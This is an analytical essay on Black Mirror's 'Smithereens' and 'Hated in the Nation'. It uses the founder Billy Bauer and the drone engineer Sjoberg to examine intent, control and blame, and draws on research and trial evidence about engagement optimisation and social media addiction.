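# Black Mirror's "Smithereens" and "Hated in the Nation": makers who lose control of what they built

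## The two episodes, their makers and the question they raise

*Black Mirror* is a British anthology series about people and the technology they live with, and each episode has a new story and cast. Charlie Brooker, a former video-game reviewer and comedy writer, created the series and writes most of its episodes. He runs it with Annabel Jones. Channel 4 broadcast the first series in 2011. Netflix took over from the third series, after outbidding Channel 4 with an offer of $40 million.

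In both "Hated in the Nation" and "Smithereens", a maker, meaning someone who built or runs a technology, cannot stop the harm it does. Brooker wrote both episodes and James Hawes directed them. "Hated in the Nation", which runs 89 minutes, closed the third series on 21 October 2016. Its maker is Rasmus Sjoberg, the engineer who leads the project behind a fleet of robot bees. "Smithereens", which runs 70 minutes, came out on 5 June 2019 as the second of three episodes in series five. Its maker is Billy Bauer, the founder of a social network.

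Neither Bauer nor Sjoberg gets out of his difficulty, and few of Brooker's characters do. Brooker told August on a screenwriting podcast (*The One with Charlie Brooker, Transcript*, 2019) that in many of his stories somebody slowly realises they are in a trap, struggles, and finds that it gets worse. A plot like that ends badly whatever the technology, so the two men's failures are not evidence of what a real founder or engineer could do. The episodes do give enough detail about both cases for readers to argue over them.

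### "Smithereens"

"Smithereens" is set in 2018, mostly in and around London, and contains no futuristic technology. The fictional company Smithereen (without the final s) resembles Twitter. Persona, which is close to Facebook, and Hitcher, which is close to Uber, are also fictional companies that matter to the plot.

Chris Gillhaney (Andrew Scott), a former teacher who drives for Hitcher, waits for fares outside Smithereen's London office every day and asks each passenger whether they work there. He also attends a grief group, where he meets Hayley Blackwood (Amanda Drew), whose daughter killed herself. Hayley has been trying to guess the password to her daughter's Persona account, hoping to learn why. One day Jaden Tommins (Damson Idris), a passenger on his way to the airport in a good suit with expensive luggage, tells Chris that he works at Smithereen. Chris offers him a faster route,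 pulls a gun on him and zip-ties his wrists.

The plan starts to fail at once. Chris is furious to learn that Jaden is a newly arrived 22-year-old intern. He wants Jaden in the boot, but Jaden is claustrophobic and protests so hard that Chris lets him lie on the back seat with a bag over his head. When Jaden sits up, a police officer sees him and a chase begins. Chris swerves to avoid two teenage cyclists and stalls in a field, where the police surround the car. Chris's one demand is to speak to Billy Bauer.

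Most of the next half hour follows characters other than Billy Bauer, who does not appear until the 44th minute, according to Refinery29's *Black Mirror Season 5, Episode 2 Recap* (2019). Chris sends a photograph of Jaden at gunpoint to Jaden's superior. The problem then reaches a woman from human resources, the head of the London office, and finally Penelope Wu, the chief operating officer in America, who has a lawyer, an analyst and an FBI agent at hand. The British side includes Chief Superintendent Linda Grace and a negotiator. Chris, who has read up on negotiators' tactics, sends the negotiator away by threatening the hostage. teochewthunder's *Film Review* (2025), a blog post that goes through the cast role by role, dismisses most of these parts as superfluous. That may be fair as a judgment of the storytelling, but the parts matter to the question of who controls a company, because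 they show how many people stand between a user and the founder.

While Chris waits, Smithereen's staff learn more about him than the police do, and sooner. They use his phone number to find his account, which shows his posts, his total hours on the app, the number of people who have blocked him (none) and a cloud of the words he uses most. They work out that his fiancée, Tamsin, died after a collision with a drunk driver three years earlier. They also listen to the inside of the car while he is on hold, and this nearly gets someone killed, though nobody involved wants shooting to start. Chris tells Jaden the gun is a fake to calm him. The staff overhear this apparently good news and tell the police. Two teenagers at the roadside overhear the police and post the news on Smithereen. Chris notices officers creeping closer, checks the app and finds the posts. He fires the gun into the air to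 prove it is real, and snipers shoot at him and miss.

Chris now gives the company five minutes. Bauer (Topher Grace) is on a ten-day silent retreat in the Utah desert, but he has already given up on the silence when an employee reaches him. Wu and the FBI advise him not to call Chris, but he does. He finds the number through "God mode", an override that he describes, according to The Independent, as one of the few privileges of his position.

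Chris mostly just wants to tell someone what happened. He was driving home at night with Tamsin asleep beside him when his phone buzzed because somebody had liked his comment on a photograph of a dog. While he was looking down, another car hit them. Everyone blamed the other driver, who was drunk and died. Tamsin died two months later, and Chris never told anyone about the phone. He has heard that Bauer's company makes the app addictive on purpose. "Here's a bit of user feedback," he says in dialogue quoted by Rice Media. "Maybe factor that into your next update." Bauer apologises and says that he started all this, cannot stop it and is going to quit. Chris, who isn't interested in a billionaire's troubles, cuts him short.

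Chris then makes clear that he will release Jaden and then kill himself. Bauer begs to help. Chris asks for one favour, and Bauer gets Persona to give Hayley the password she has been trying to guess. She opens the account, but the viewer never learns what is in it.

Jaden, now free, will not leave the car. Suicide has already damaged his own family, and he tries to wrestle the gun away from Chris. From outside, it looks as if Chris is attacking him. A sniper fires into the car on Grace's orders, and the episode cuts away. People all over the world look at a notification, then put the phone down or scroll on. Bustle's *The 'Black Mirror' "Smithereens" Ending Is Ambiguous* points out that one man does this while driving. Bauer looks stricken for a moment, closes his eyes and goes back to meditating. Refinery29 suggests that either Chris alone died or both men did. In Den of Geek's *Black Mirror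 season 5*, an interview with Brooker and Jones, Brooker says the ending was "always deliberately" ambiguous.

### "Hated in the Nation"

The earlier episode, "Hated in the Nation", is a police story and much bloodier than "Smithereens". It is set a few years in the future, in a Britain whose bees have died out. The government has deployed Autonomous Drone Insects (ADIs), made by a company called Granular, across the country to pollinate plants in the bees' place. Detective Chief Inspector Karin Parke (Kelly Macdonald) tells the story as testimony to a public inquiry, so it is clear from the first scene that something has gone wrong on a very large scale.

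Her account begins with Jo Powers (Elizabeth Berrington), a newspaper columnist who is receiving widespread abuse for an article that insulted a disability rights activist. Police find her at home with her throat cut. Her husband, who is in hospital, insists that she cut it herself with a wine bottle. Parke and her new partner Blue Coulson (Faye Marsay), a trainee detective who knows computers, trace a cake with an abusive message to Liza Bahar, a primary school teacher. Other people had helped pay for it, and Bahar is indignant that the police have come only to her. She had also posted Powers's name with the hashtag #DeathTo, which she took for a harmless game. The autopsy finds an ADI in the pain centre of Powers's brain, which suggests she had most likely been trying to cut the pain out.

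The next day's target is Tusk (Charles Babalola), a rapper who has mocked a child fan on television. He has a seizure, and doctors put him in an MRI scanner, where the magnet pulls an ADI out through his eye. Shaun Li (Benedict Wong) of the National Crime Agency joins the case.

Coulson then finds the game, which automated accounts have been spreading through a video that lists its four rules. Players pick a target and post the target's name and photograph with #DeathTo. The most popular target dies after five o'clock that day, and the count resets at midnight. The rules can be heard in the clip that opens Fresh Air's *'Black Mirror' Creator Dramatizes Our Worst Nightmares About Technology* (2016), a radio interview with Brooker.

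Clara Meades (Holli Dempsey), a young woman, is now at the top of the list for a disrespectful photograph at a war memorial. Parke and Coulson rush her to a safe house while Sjoberg (Jonas Karlsson) watches Granular's system for intruders, but he loses control of every ADI. The swarm settles around the house, one drone gets in through an extractor fan, and Meades dies in front of the two detectives. Coulson works out that the drones are recognising faces, and Sjoberg has to explain why pollinators have that ability. According to Melbourne Law School's *Black Mirror's "Hated in the Nation"*, the government let the project go ahead on condition that the ADIs carried facial recognition and that the security services could see through them.

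By this point everyone knows from the news what the hashtag does, and people use it more. The new leading target is the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Tom Pickering, whom the public detest for cutting disability benefits.

Parke interviews people who have worked at Granular. One of them, Tess Wallander, once tried to kill herself after many people attacked her over a post. Her flatmate and colleague Garrett Scholes (Duncan Pow), who had worked on the ADIs, saved her. Coulson finds Scholes's manifesto in the memory of the drone that killed Powers, along with a selfie whose location data leads the police to his hideout. He has gone, but he has left a hard drive containing his hacking tools. Another officer on the case, Nick Shelton, posts "#DeathTo Garrett Scholes" to see if it provokes him.

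The drive also holds a list of the identifying numbers of every phone whose owner has used the hashtag. Parke works out, while there is still time to act, that the public vote was bait and the voters were the target all along. Scholes's manifesto was about making people face the consequences of what they say, and he compiled the list to do that. Li wants Sjoberg to use what they have found to shut the ADIs down. Parke argues that Scholes is probably counting on that, but Li overrules her and forces the shutdown through. The drones go dead and the shutdown seems to have worked, but then they wake and go after everyone on the list, killing 387,036 people. The dead include Shelton and Bahar. teochewthunder (2023) found Bahar's death an excessive punishment and suspected that Brooker made it excessive on purpose. Parke and Coulson walk through a hall of body bags.

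Coulson has disappeared, and everyone assumes she has killed herself. After Parke finishes giving evidence, she learns from a message on her phone that Coulson is alive and has found Scholes in another country.

### Where the stories came from

Some of what happens in "Hated in the Nation" had happened to Brooker. In 2004, before Twitter, he ended a column in *The Guardian* with a joke about George W. Bush that named three men who had shot at presidents, two of them assassins, and asked where they were now. The joke spread, the newspaper apologised and took the piece down, and Brooker received what he described to Fresh Air as "blood-curdling messages". It stayed with him that the people shouting at him moved on to somebody else the next day, and then to somebody else again, while he felt as if a cloud had settled over him. He said a character in the episode describes the same thing as a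 change in the weather. Early in the episode, Parke uses the same image to mean that the hatred passes. In a line quoted in VODzilla.co's *Netflix UK TV review*, she says that internet hatred "drifts off like weather", but the case proves her wrong.

Screen Rant overstates the connection when it calls the episode a dramatisation of that real event. Brooker's first idea was that people would vote for someone and a robot would kill the winner, an idea he also used for a later episode, "Metalhead". Jon Ronson's book *So You've Been Publicly Shamed* (2015) also influenced the script. One of Ronson's cases is a woman whose working life suffered badly after a picture of her swearing beside a military cemetery sign spread online, and Clara Meades clearly resembles her. Brooker also had in mind the hate mail that the comedian Stewart Lee received over a musical. For Scholes he drew on Ted Kaczynski,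 the American known as the Unabomber, and the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Behring Breivik, both of whom wrote manifestos.

Brooker found "Hated in the Nation" hard to write. He had parodied police dramas but never written a straight one, and he stopped halfway through the script to work on other episodes. When he returned to it, he added Parke's inquiry as a quick way to explain things. Hawes shot the episode in 23 days at 32 locations, mostly in London. The design company Painting Practice drew the ADIs to pass for bees but still look unpleasant.

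Brooker started "Smithereens" with Hayley. He wanted to write about someone trying to get into a dead person's account, and he wanted to set an episode squarely in the present. He dropped the idea of explaining the daughter's suicide because any explanation would have been glib. The kidnapping was partly inspired by an Uber ride. Brooker was looking at his phone when he noticed that the car had stopped, that he did not know where he was, and that the driver was rummaging in the boot. The driver was getting himself a bottle of water because it was a hot day. Chris's secret, the glance at the phone on which the argument with Bauer depends, came "pretty much last", Brooker told Den of Geek, after he had read about people who answered their phones just before something terrible happened.

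Filming in England overlapped with work on *Bandersnatch*, the interactive *Black Mirror* film that Netflix released at the end of 2018. Scott asked to shoot his scenes roughly in story order. He could not drive, so the crew mounted the car on a moving platform and he mimed the steering. Grace shot his half of the phone call in Spain, with another actor reading Chris's lines off camera.

### What Brooker and Jones wanted Bauer to be

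The retreat in Utah is based on a real event. In 2018 Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, announced on the site that he had been away on a silent retreat. Brooker told Gorton in *Charlie Brooker* (2019), an interview for the magazine *Dazed*, that he saw the replies fill up at once with users complaining that the site was hell and that Nazis were running around in it. The scene struck him because it resembled the situation of Chris, who also meditates and is also trying, without much success, to keep control of his own mind.

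Bauer is not a portrait of Dorsey, though. Brooker has said he had no particular chief executive in mind and did not want a cartoon villain. He described Bauer to Gorton as a man "struggling to be at the helm of this thing he's created", which had turned into something he "didn't quite see coming". He also said Bauer thinks of himself as a liberal, hippyish sort of person. Jones has said Bauer is as lost as Chris and feels out of control. In her account, the people behind the product are not bad either. Companies try to make the most attractive means of communication they can, and the more attractive it gets, the more addictive it becomes.

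Topher Grace was less sure. He had expected a villain as he read the script and was surprised to find this man instead, but he told an interviewer that he did not know whether Bauer was as trapped as he claims. His doubt is reasonable, because almost everything the viewer knows about Bauer's helplessness comes from Bauer, who is on the phone to an armed man and badly wants him to put the gun down. Brooker and Jones can say what they meant by the character, but whether a founder in his position would really be powerless depends on how companies work.

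Brooker's sentence about the helm also contains two separate ideas. Not having seen something coming concerns what a person foresaw and intended, while struggling at the helm concerns what he can do about it now. Neither idea settles whether anyone should blame him for the result.

### Intending, stopping and being to blame

We can ask three questions about each maker: did he intend the harm, could he stop it, and is he to blame for it? Bauer mixes the answers together on the phone. Sloan Science & Film's *People as Commodity* reports him saying in the call that he never intended the harm. He also says that he cannot stop it and that he is sorry. A listener can easily take the first two statements as a reason not to blame him.

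A maker intends a harm if he aims at it, either for its own sake or as a step towards something else. He can stop it if some action available to him at the time would end or redirect it, and he has lost control when he no longer has any such action. Blame depends on his intention, his ability to stop the harm, and other things, such as what he knew, what he could have found out, and what he chose before he lost control.

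Chris is not a maker, but his crash shows that a person can blame himself for something he did not intend and may not have been able to prevent. A drunk driver might have hit the car even if Chris had been watching the road. Other people blame the drunk driver, but Chris blames himself so completely that he means to die. Li, by contrast, has the power to leave the drones alone. He intends to save lives, but he uses his authority to do the one thing that sets off the massacre, after a colleague has told him why he should not.

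"Hated in the Nation" has no counterpart to Bauer, the social platform founder in "Smithereens", and this affects every comparison between the two episodes. People choose the victims with a hashtag on a network whose owners never appear. The maker the viewer meets is Sjoberg, the project leader at a drone company, who can answer for the bees but has nothing to do with the hashtag.

"Hated in the Nation" also has a murderer, Scholes, who plans the deaths with great care. He helped build the ADIs, so he is a kind of maker himself, and in his case the three answers agree: he intended the deaths, he had control, and he is to blame. Deliberately using a technology to do harm is usually called misuse, and it accounts for most of the deaths in the episode. The unintended part is narrower. Granular did not mean to build a weapon for Scholes, and people like Bahar did not know they were voting on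 a real death, at least until the news broke.

That remainder still makes Sjoberg a hard case. On the day Meades dies he has no means of calling the drones back, and nobody doubts that he would if he could. But he may well have been able to prevent the attack earlier, when Granular accepted the government's terms and put facial recognition into a pollinator, and a fair judgment of him has to consider both days. Bauer's case needs the same care, and it is harder to judge because there was no single day on which his company lost control.

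## How tuning a platform for engagement can defeat its founder's purpose

On the phone to Chris, Bauer says that Smithereen started out with humbler aims, but the staff had to keep "optimizing" and keep people engaged until the app was more like a crack pipe, or a Las Vegas casino "where we sealed off all the fucking doors". He says a whole department with "dopamine targets" works on keeping it that way. A company can follow the procedure Bauer describes with good intentions and still end up with a product its founder never wanted. Greed may well be part of it, though, and Kleinman, in *'Black Mirror' Season 5, Episode 2 “Smithereens” Says What Zuckerberg Won't*, takes the message to be that technology companies care only about money.

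Tuning a platform for engagement is usually called engagement optimisation. Engagement is whatever a platform can measure of its users' attention, such as minutes spent, clicks, replies and returns to the app. A company optimises for engagement when it repeatedly changes its product, by hand or by algorithm, in whatever way raises those numbers.

### From a purpose to a number

Bauer is vague about what Smithereen was originally for. If he wanted people to feel closer to their friends, the company could not measure that directly. It would instead use what its servers record, which is how long people keep the app open, what they tap, whom they answer and whether they come back the next day. This is sensible at first, because people mostly stop opening an app they dislike. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Facebook and runs Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, still reasons this way.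 According to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026), he argued in court that people will want to use Instagram more because it is valuable.

Once the company has a number to watch, it can run A/B tests, in which it shows two versions of the product to two randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. For example, one group might have to tap to start the next video, while the other group's next video starts automatically. If the second group stays longer, the company gives everybody that version. The test is good evidence that the change caused the extra minutes, but not that people were glad to have spent them, and the engineers can adopt the change without considering whether they were.

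Managers then give a team a target for time spent on the platform. People whose promotion depends on minutes will tend to propose changes that add minutes and to drop ideas like a message telling users that they have seen everything new and could go to bed. Bauer's department is a team of this kind. Its members may sincerely believe that longer visits mean happier users, which was the original reason for measuring time spent.

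The last step is to hand part of the tuning to a recommender system, software that chooses what each user sees. Engineers train it on records of past behaviour to predict which posts or videos a person is most likely to click on or watch to the end, and it puts those at the top. While a department can test a few changes a week on everybody, a recommender adjusts the product for each user every time they open it, and no employee looks at the individual choices.

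The sealed doors in Bauer's casino correspond to the absence of stopping points on social media. People often stop when they reach the last page of a newspaper or the closing credits of a television programme. Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, list the absence of such stopping points among the features that critics blame for compulsive use, along with likes and notifications that arrive as unpredictably as slot machine payouts. A company can arrive at either feature without studying casinos, by testing it against the alternatives and choosing whichever version keeps people on the platform longer.

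### Fifty small changes

In an invented example, the average user of an app spends 40 minutes a day on it. Over a year the company accepts fifty changes, about one a week, and each raises use by 0.5%. The first adds 12 seconds a day, which nobody would notice. But the gains compound, so by the end of the year the average is 40 × 1.005⁵⁰, or about 51 minutes a day. That is 28% more than at the start, or nearly 70 extra hours over a year. Many users might have refused if asked for 70 more hours, but nobody asked them, because no single decision at the company involved that much time.

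Those hours could still be well spent. Some of the fifty changes might make the app load faster or help people find old friends, which would serve both Bauer's purpose and the target. But a team is likely to run out of such improvements and still have a target to meet, so it turns to changes that lengthen visits for other reasons, such as an endless feed or a notification timed to bring people back.

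This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people turn it into a target. Before the minutes people spent on the app became a target, they were a fair sign of whether people liked it, because liking it was the main reason to stay. A team that searches for anything that adds minutes will find the other reasons to stay, and minutes will then rise whether people like the app or not.

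Choosing a better measure helps less than one might hope. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its news feed around a score for "meaningful social interactions". According to KEYT, the score gave different numbers of points to likes, comments and replies to invitations, and considered how the people involved knew each other. This looks much closer to measuring friendship than a count of minutes does. Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, according to The Wall Street Journal (2021). The new score helped Facebook with a decline in engagement. But publishers and political parties changed their posts to earn more points, and Facebook's own researchers found the feed becoming "an angrier place", as Columbia Journalism Review recounts. Outsiders did much of the gaming, so a company can run into Goodhart's law even if its own staff behave well.

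### What a count of minutes leaves out

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask whether a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy could still go wrong by maximising engagement. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

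In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each item on the feed, there is a chance *p* that the impulsive self takes over and the user goes straight to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise, the thoughtful self decides whether to stay. After each item there is also a chance *q* that the thoughtful self still wants more, and once it has had enough, it gets nothing further from the session. On average, a user sees 1/(1 − *q*) items they wanted and another *p*/(1 − *p*) they would rather have skipped.

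The numbers in the table below are invented. A wanted item is worth 2 units to the user, an unwanted one is worth nothing, and the time spent on either would be worth 1 away from the app. Each wanted item is therefore a net gain of 1 and each unwanted one a net loss of 1.

| Version of the app | *p* | *q* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
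| Starting version | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Better content | 0.5 | 0.944 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| Harder to put down | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.95 | 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

Better content and a more compulsive design each lengthen the session from 11 items to 19. The two changes would score the same in an A/B test of session length, although one nearly doubles what the user gets out of the app and the other removes almost all of it. In the bottom row, the user's thoughtful self can see that the app isn't worth opening and stops opening it. Kleinberg and colleagues can therefore explain why a heavy user might suddenly delete the app account. Engagement rises with each change until that user leaves, so the company gets no warning from its engagement metric.

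This model shows only that such an outcome is possible. It also treats the thoughtful self as the real person, which a reader may not accept. Somebody who regrets an evening of silly videos may simply undervalue fun. Kleinberg and colleagues don't think that everything with an impulsive appeal is bad for people. They advise platforms to use information besides behaviour to find out which of their content is like crisps and which is like salad.

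Chris's crash is an extreme case of what engagement figures leave out. While he was driving, his phone buzzed because somebody had liked his comment on a photograph, and he looked. Smithereen's records would count that as a successful notification. The company knows how many hours Chris has spent on the app, but it has no figure for what he was doing when he looked at it, and its record of the session doesn't include Tamsin, who was asleep in the passenger seat.

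### Time targets at Facebook and Instagram

Real companies have set targets like the ones Bauer describes, and much of the evidence came out in court in 2026. A young woman, identified in court as K.G.M., sued Meta and Google's YouTube over what she said their apps had done to her as a child. Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles in February, a month before the jury found both companies negligent. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing time spent by 12% in the following year. Axios describes the goal as covering users in general, while Macquarie University's *Zuckerberg borrows Big Tobacco playbook in landmark social media addiction trial* says it was about teenagers. Cyprus Mail (2026) reports emails with double-digit goals from both 2014 and 2015. If each accepted change added half a per cent, 23 of them would meet a target of 12%.

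According to Block and Sulkin's *Mark Zuckerberg's Courtroom Reckoning* (2026), Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, once made it a company goal to increase the total time teenagers spent on the app. Lanier also went through internal documents with goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which has a minimum age of 13. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context of an email more than ten years old. He added that the right way to build things was to make useful services for people to connect with family and friends. We supposed roughly the same purpose for Bauer, and Zuckerberg's company pursued it by setting targets for the time users spent.

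Zuckerberg's main defence was that Meta had stopped pursuing this goal, and he told the jury that he was "not trying to maximize the amount of time people spend every month". Fortune (2026) reports that in a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, he conceded that he had set goals for teenagers' time, but said that the company had focused on other metrics since some point in 2017. His claim has some support in a January 2018 report from Facebook, covered by Fortune (2018), that changes to its news feed had cut the time people spent on the site by roughly 5%. Facebook went ahead with the changes anyway.

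There are also reasons for doubt. Zuckerberg had once told Congress that Instagram employees had no goals for increasing time, and when Lanier produced documents that seemed to contradict him, he replied that there had been such goals previously. Lanier also produced a 2022 list of "milestones" for Instagram, in which the average user's daily time on the app rose from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg disputed that a milestone is a goal. KQ2 quotes him as testifying, "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see." Whether the difference matters depends on what happened to managers who missed a milestone. Even if Meta did give up targets for time, a team can tune a product in the same way for other kinds of engagement, such as likes, comments and returns to the app.

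Bauer's speech has another forerunner that Brooker could have read before writing it. Axios' *Sean Parker unloads on Facebook* reports what Parker, Facebook's first president, said in 2017 about the thinking behind the early social applications. He said the aim was to consume as much of people's time and conscious attention as possible. Users would get "a little dopamine hit every once in a while" when someone liked or commented on a photo, which would lead them to post more and collect more likes. He named himself, Zuckerberg and the Instagram founder Kevin Systrom among those who had understood this consciously, then added, in a line Gorton quotes, "And we did it anyway."

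If Parker is right that the founders wanted people's attention from the beginning, there was no innocent purpose for engagement optimisation to defeat, and Bauer's line that "it wasn't supposed to be like this" would look self-serving. But Parker was speaking years later, as a critic of the company, and was describing several other people's thinking as well as his own. The emails are better evidence because they date from the time, and in them Zuckerberg explicitly asks for more minutes. They do not show whether he thought the extra minutes would be good for people, and he may well have thought so.

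### How much of the time people would rather not spend

The table above divided a session into items the user wanted and items the user did not, and economists have tried to measure that division in real people. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook advertisements (*Digital Addiction*, 2022). Participants installed an Android app that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and their web browsers.

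The researchers paid one randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. The effect faded gradually once the payments stopped, but six weeks later the group still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, so habit had helped keep their use high.

To study self-control, the researchers also gave some participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Although nobody paid them to use it, 89% did, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which suggests they didn't fully trust themselves to put the phone down.

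The three economists then fitted a model of choice to these results. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief that returns to the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 for 13%. When the researchers asked people directly, about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

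The 31% figure has weaknesses, and Allcott and colleagues list several of them. The participants had volunteered for a study of phone use during the first months of the pandemic. The researchers also walked them through setting their limits, and a tool deep in a settings menu would have had less effect. Weighting the sample to resemble the country made the estimate larger. Short-form video has spread since 2020, and the study included no one under 18. The experiment also measures how much people overuse these apps, not why. Some people would have had trouble putting down an app that nobody had tuned, so tuning by a department like Bauer's does not account for all of the 48 minutes.

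People can also overuse an app and still benefit from it. Participants who cut down reported better concentration, but the effects on happiness, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance. Allcott and colleagues estimate that lapses of self-control cost American users about $20 billion a year. They cite estimates of the benefits from a single platform that range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. On these figures, most users are better off with the apps than without them, but would be better off still if they used them somewhat less. Some people will fare much worse, and a company that tracks only average minutes of use cannot identify them.

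The brief also suggests a way to tell a feature that people enjoy from one that takes advantage of them. Both increase the time people spend on the platform, but users choosing in advance would want only the first. A company could ask users which features they would choose, though a team with a target for time spent has little reason to.

### Dopamine and the word "addiction"

A phone cannot measure dopamine, so Bauer's "dopamine targets" must mean ordinary targets for taps, minutes or return visits, but the name is still loaded. Macquarie University reports that the Los Angeles jury saw an email in which a Meta researcher wrote "IG is a drug" and added that Mosseri had "freaked out" at talk of dopamine.

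Dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, has to do with wanting rewards, though people often speak of it as if it were pleasure itself. The research that Gunschera and colleagues review separates wanting, meaning how much effort a person or an animal will make to get a reward, from liking. Liking depends more on other chemicals, chiefly the brain's own opioids and cannabinoids. One leading theory of drug addiction holds that repeated use makes the wanting system increasingly sensitive while liking stays level or fades, so that addicts chase a drug they no longer much enjoy. Since dopamine plays a part in working for rewards in general, it is unsurprising that a like on a photograph involves some. The question is whether heavy use of an app changes wanting in the way that drugs do.

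Gunschera and colleagues tested this by measuring how willing people were to work for time on TikTok. In one experiment, 95 participants repeatedly chose whether to make an effort in exchange for time on TikTok or, in another session, on Netflix. They were no more willing to work for TikTok than for Netflix. Relative to how much they liked each one, they wanted TikTok more, but this was because they liked it less. In another experiment, with 235 participants, the 122 who described themselves as addicted to TikTok were no more willing to work for it than the others. When the researchers made TikTok less pleasant by removing its colour and sound, the self-described addicts did not show the unusual indifference to a worsened reward that is seen in drug addiction.

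These experiments give little support to the crack pipe comparison, although the results are weaker than they may sound. Nobody measured dopamine directly, and the statistical evidence that the groups were alike was slight. Using Netflix as the comparison also made a difference harder to detect, since its programmes start by themselves too. The experiments count against the specific claim that these apps act on the brain's motivation system as drugs do, but they leave open whether people use the apps more than they want to.

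Some psychologists would drop the word "addiction" for most heavy use. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users, according to Nature Asia's summary of their paper, *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025). In their sample, 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction, such as craving and withdrawal. Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media encourage this overestimate. Over three years they found 4,383 American articles with the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 with "social media habit". They also think the label does harm. When they prompted people in another sample of 824 users to think of their use as an addiction, they felt less in control of it and blamed themselves and the platform more. Anderson told Caltech Magazine that thinking of it as a habit helps people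 make better choices.

Other estimates are far higher. *Physical activity and social media addiction* cites a pooled estimate of 18.4% among university students, from 51 studies with over 35,000 participants. Students are younger than Anderson and Wood's sample, whose average age was 44, and studies use different questionnaires and cutoff scores for addiction. No official diagnosis exists to settle the matter. The standard American manual of mental disorders lists gambling as a behavioural addiction, but not social media use.

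Meta benefits from a narrow definition of "addictive." At the trial it distinguished "problematic" use from "clinically addictive" use and argued that it was not responsible for what extreme use did to people's mental health, according to Defector's *Meta's Defense In Social Media Addiction Trial Is Basically A Shrug* (2026). Even if psychologists are right about the clinical term, that doesn't show Meta is right about its responsibility. When economists call something addictive, they mean only that using it now makes people use it more later, and that they use it more than they planned. Allcott and colleagues found both, though a product can meet this definition and still be far less addictive than crack.

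The casino is the better of Bauer's two comparisons. It allows for visitors who enjoy themselves and leave, and for a smaller number who lose a great deal, and it emphasizes how the owners arranged the building. Chris also didn't have to be an addict in any sense to crash the car. Brooker, once a heavy smoker who would light a cigarette first thing in the morning without thinking, told Gorton that he now reaches for his phone "on autopilot". That kind of habit is enough to make a driver look down when a phone buzzes.

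## Whether Billy Bauer could stop what he started

Bauer tells Chris twice that he can do nothing to stop what he started, and he calls himself "some kind of bullshit frontman" in the part of the speech Kleinman quotes. Some reviewers believe him. CinemaBlend's *Black Mirror Season 5's Topher Grace Shares His Take On The Ending* describes a man whose influence over his creation became irrelevant long ago. Rice Media also finds him sincere, but hopes real executives will realise "they are not powerless to make substantive changes" before somebody takes a hostage.

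The people who made the episode also disagree. Annabel Jones thinks Bauer is as lost as Chris, while Topher Grace was not sure Bauer is as trapped as he says. In TheWrap's *‘Black Mirror’: How Topher Grace Traveled Into the Past for ‘Smithereens’*, Grace adds that founders like Bauer understand publicity, and that Bauer believes in his crisis "whether or not it's real". So Bauer could be honest with Chris about how he feels and still be wrong about what he could do.

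### Bauer's claim as an argument

Bauer is upset and speaks in fragments, so his claim needs some filling in before anyone can test it. A fair version would be:

1. The harm comes from engagement optimisation.
2. Smithereen's staff, investors and rivals keep the optimisation going.
3. Bauer cannot change what any of them do.
4. So there is nothing he can do to stop the harm.

Bauer himself mentions only his staff, specifically the department with dopamine targets. Including investors and rivals strengthens the case that he couldn't stop what he started, because a chief executive can normally give orders to a department but not to them.

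The claim that the harm comes from optimisation is only partly right. Optimisation helps to explain why Chris's phone buzzed over a liked comment and why he looked, but some people would overuse an app that nobody had tuned, and the other driver was drunk. Some of the harm would therefore continue even if Bauer shut the department down. He has less power than the argument assumes, but he also can't blame the department for all of the harm.

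Bauer's conclusion that he can do nothing also goes further than his premises. A founder who could not end the optimisation might still remove one bad feature, publish what the company knows about its heaviest users, or ask for a law. Bauer himself gets Hayley her daughter's password a few minutes after saying he can do nothing. That helps one person but doesn't change the app, so a defender could fairly reply that he was talking about the app. The question is then whether he really cannot change what the staff, the investors and the rivals do.

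### What "god mode" shows about his power

A founder with power over one user's data can look up or use what the company holds about that person. Power over the product lets him decide what the app does for everybody, such as whether a like makes a phone buzz. Power over the company lets him decide who runs it and what it aims for, even when investors object. With power over the market, he could get other companies to change too, or at least keep his users if they didn't.

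People can have any one of these powers without the others. A junior engineer may be able to read a stranger's messages but have no say in what the company builds, and a large shareholder may be able to sack the chief executive without seeing a user's record.

Bauer does have power over one user's data. Bustle recounts that he hangs up on the FBI agent and uses "god mode" to find Chris's number himself. But plenty of others at Smithereen have this kind of power. His staff had already dug up Chris's history and listened to him through his phone, which Goomba Stomp points out the police could not have done without a warrant.

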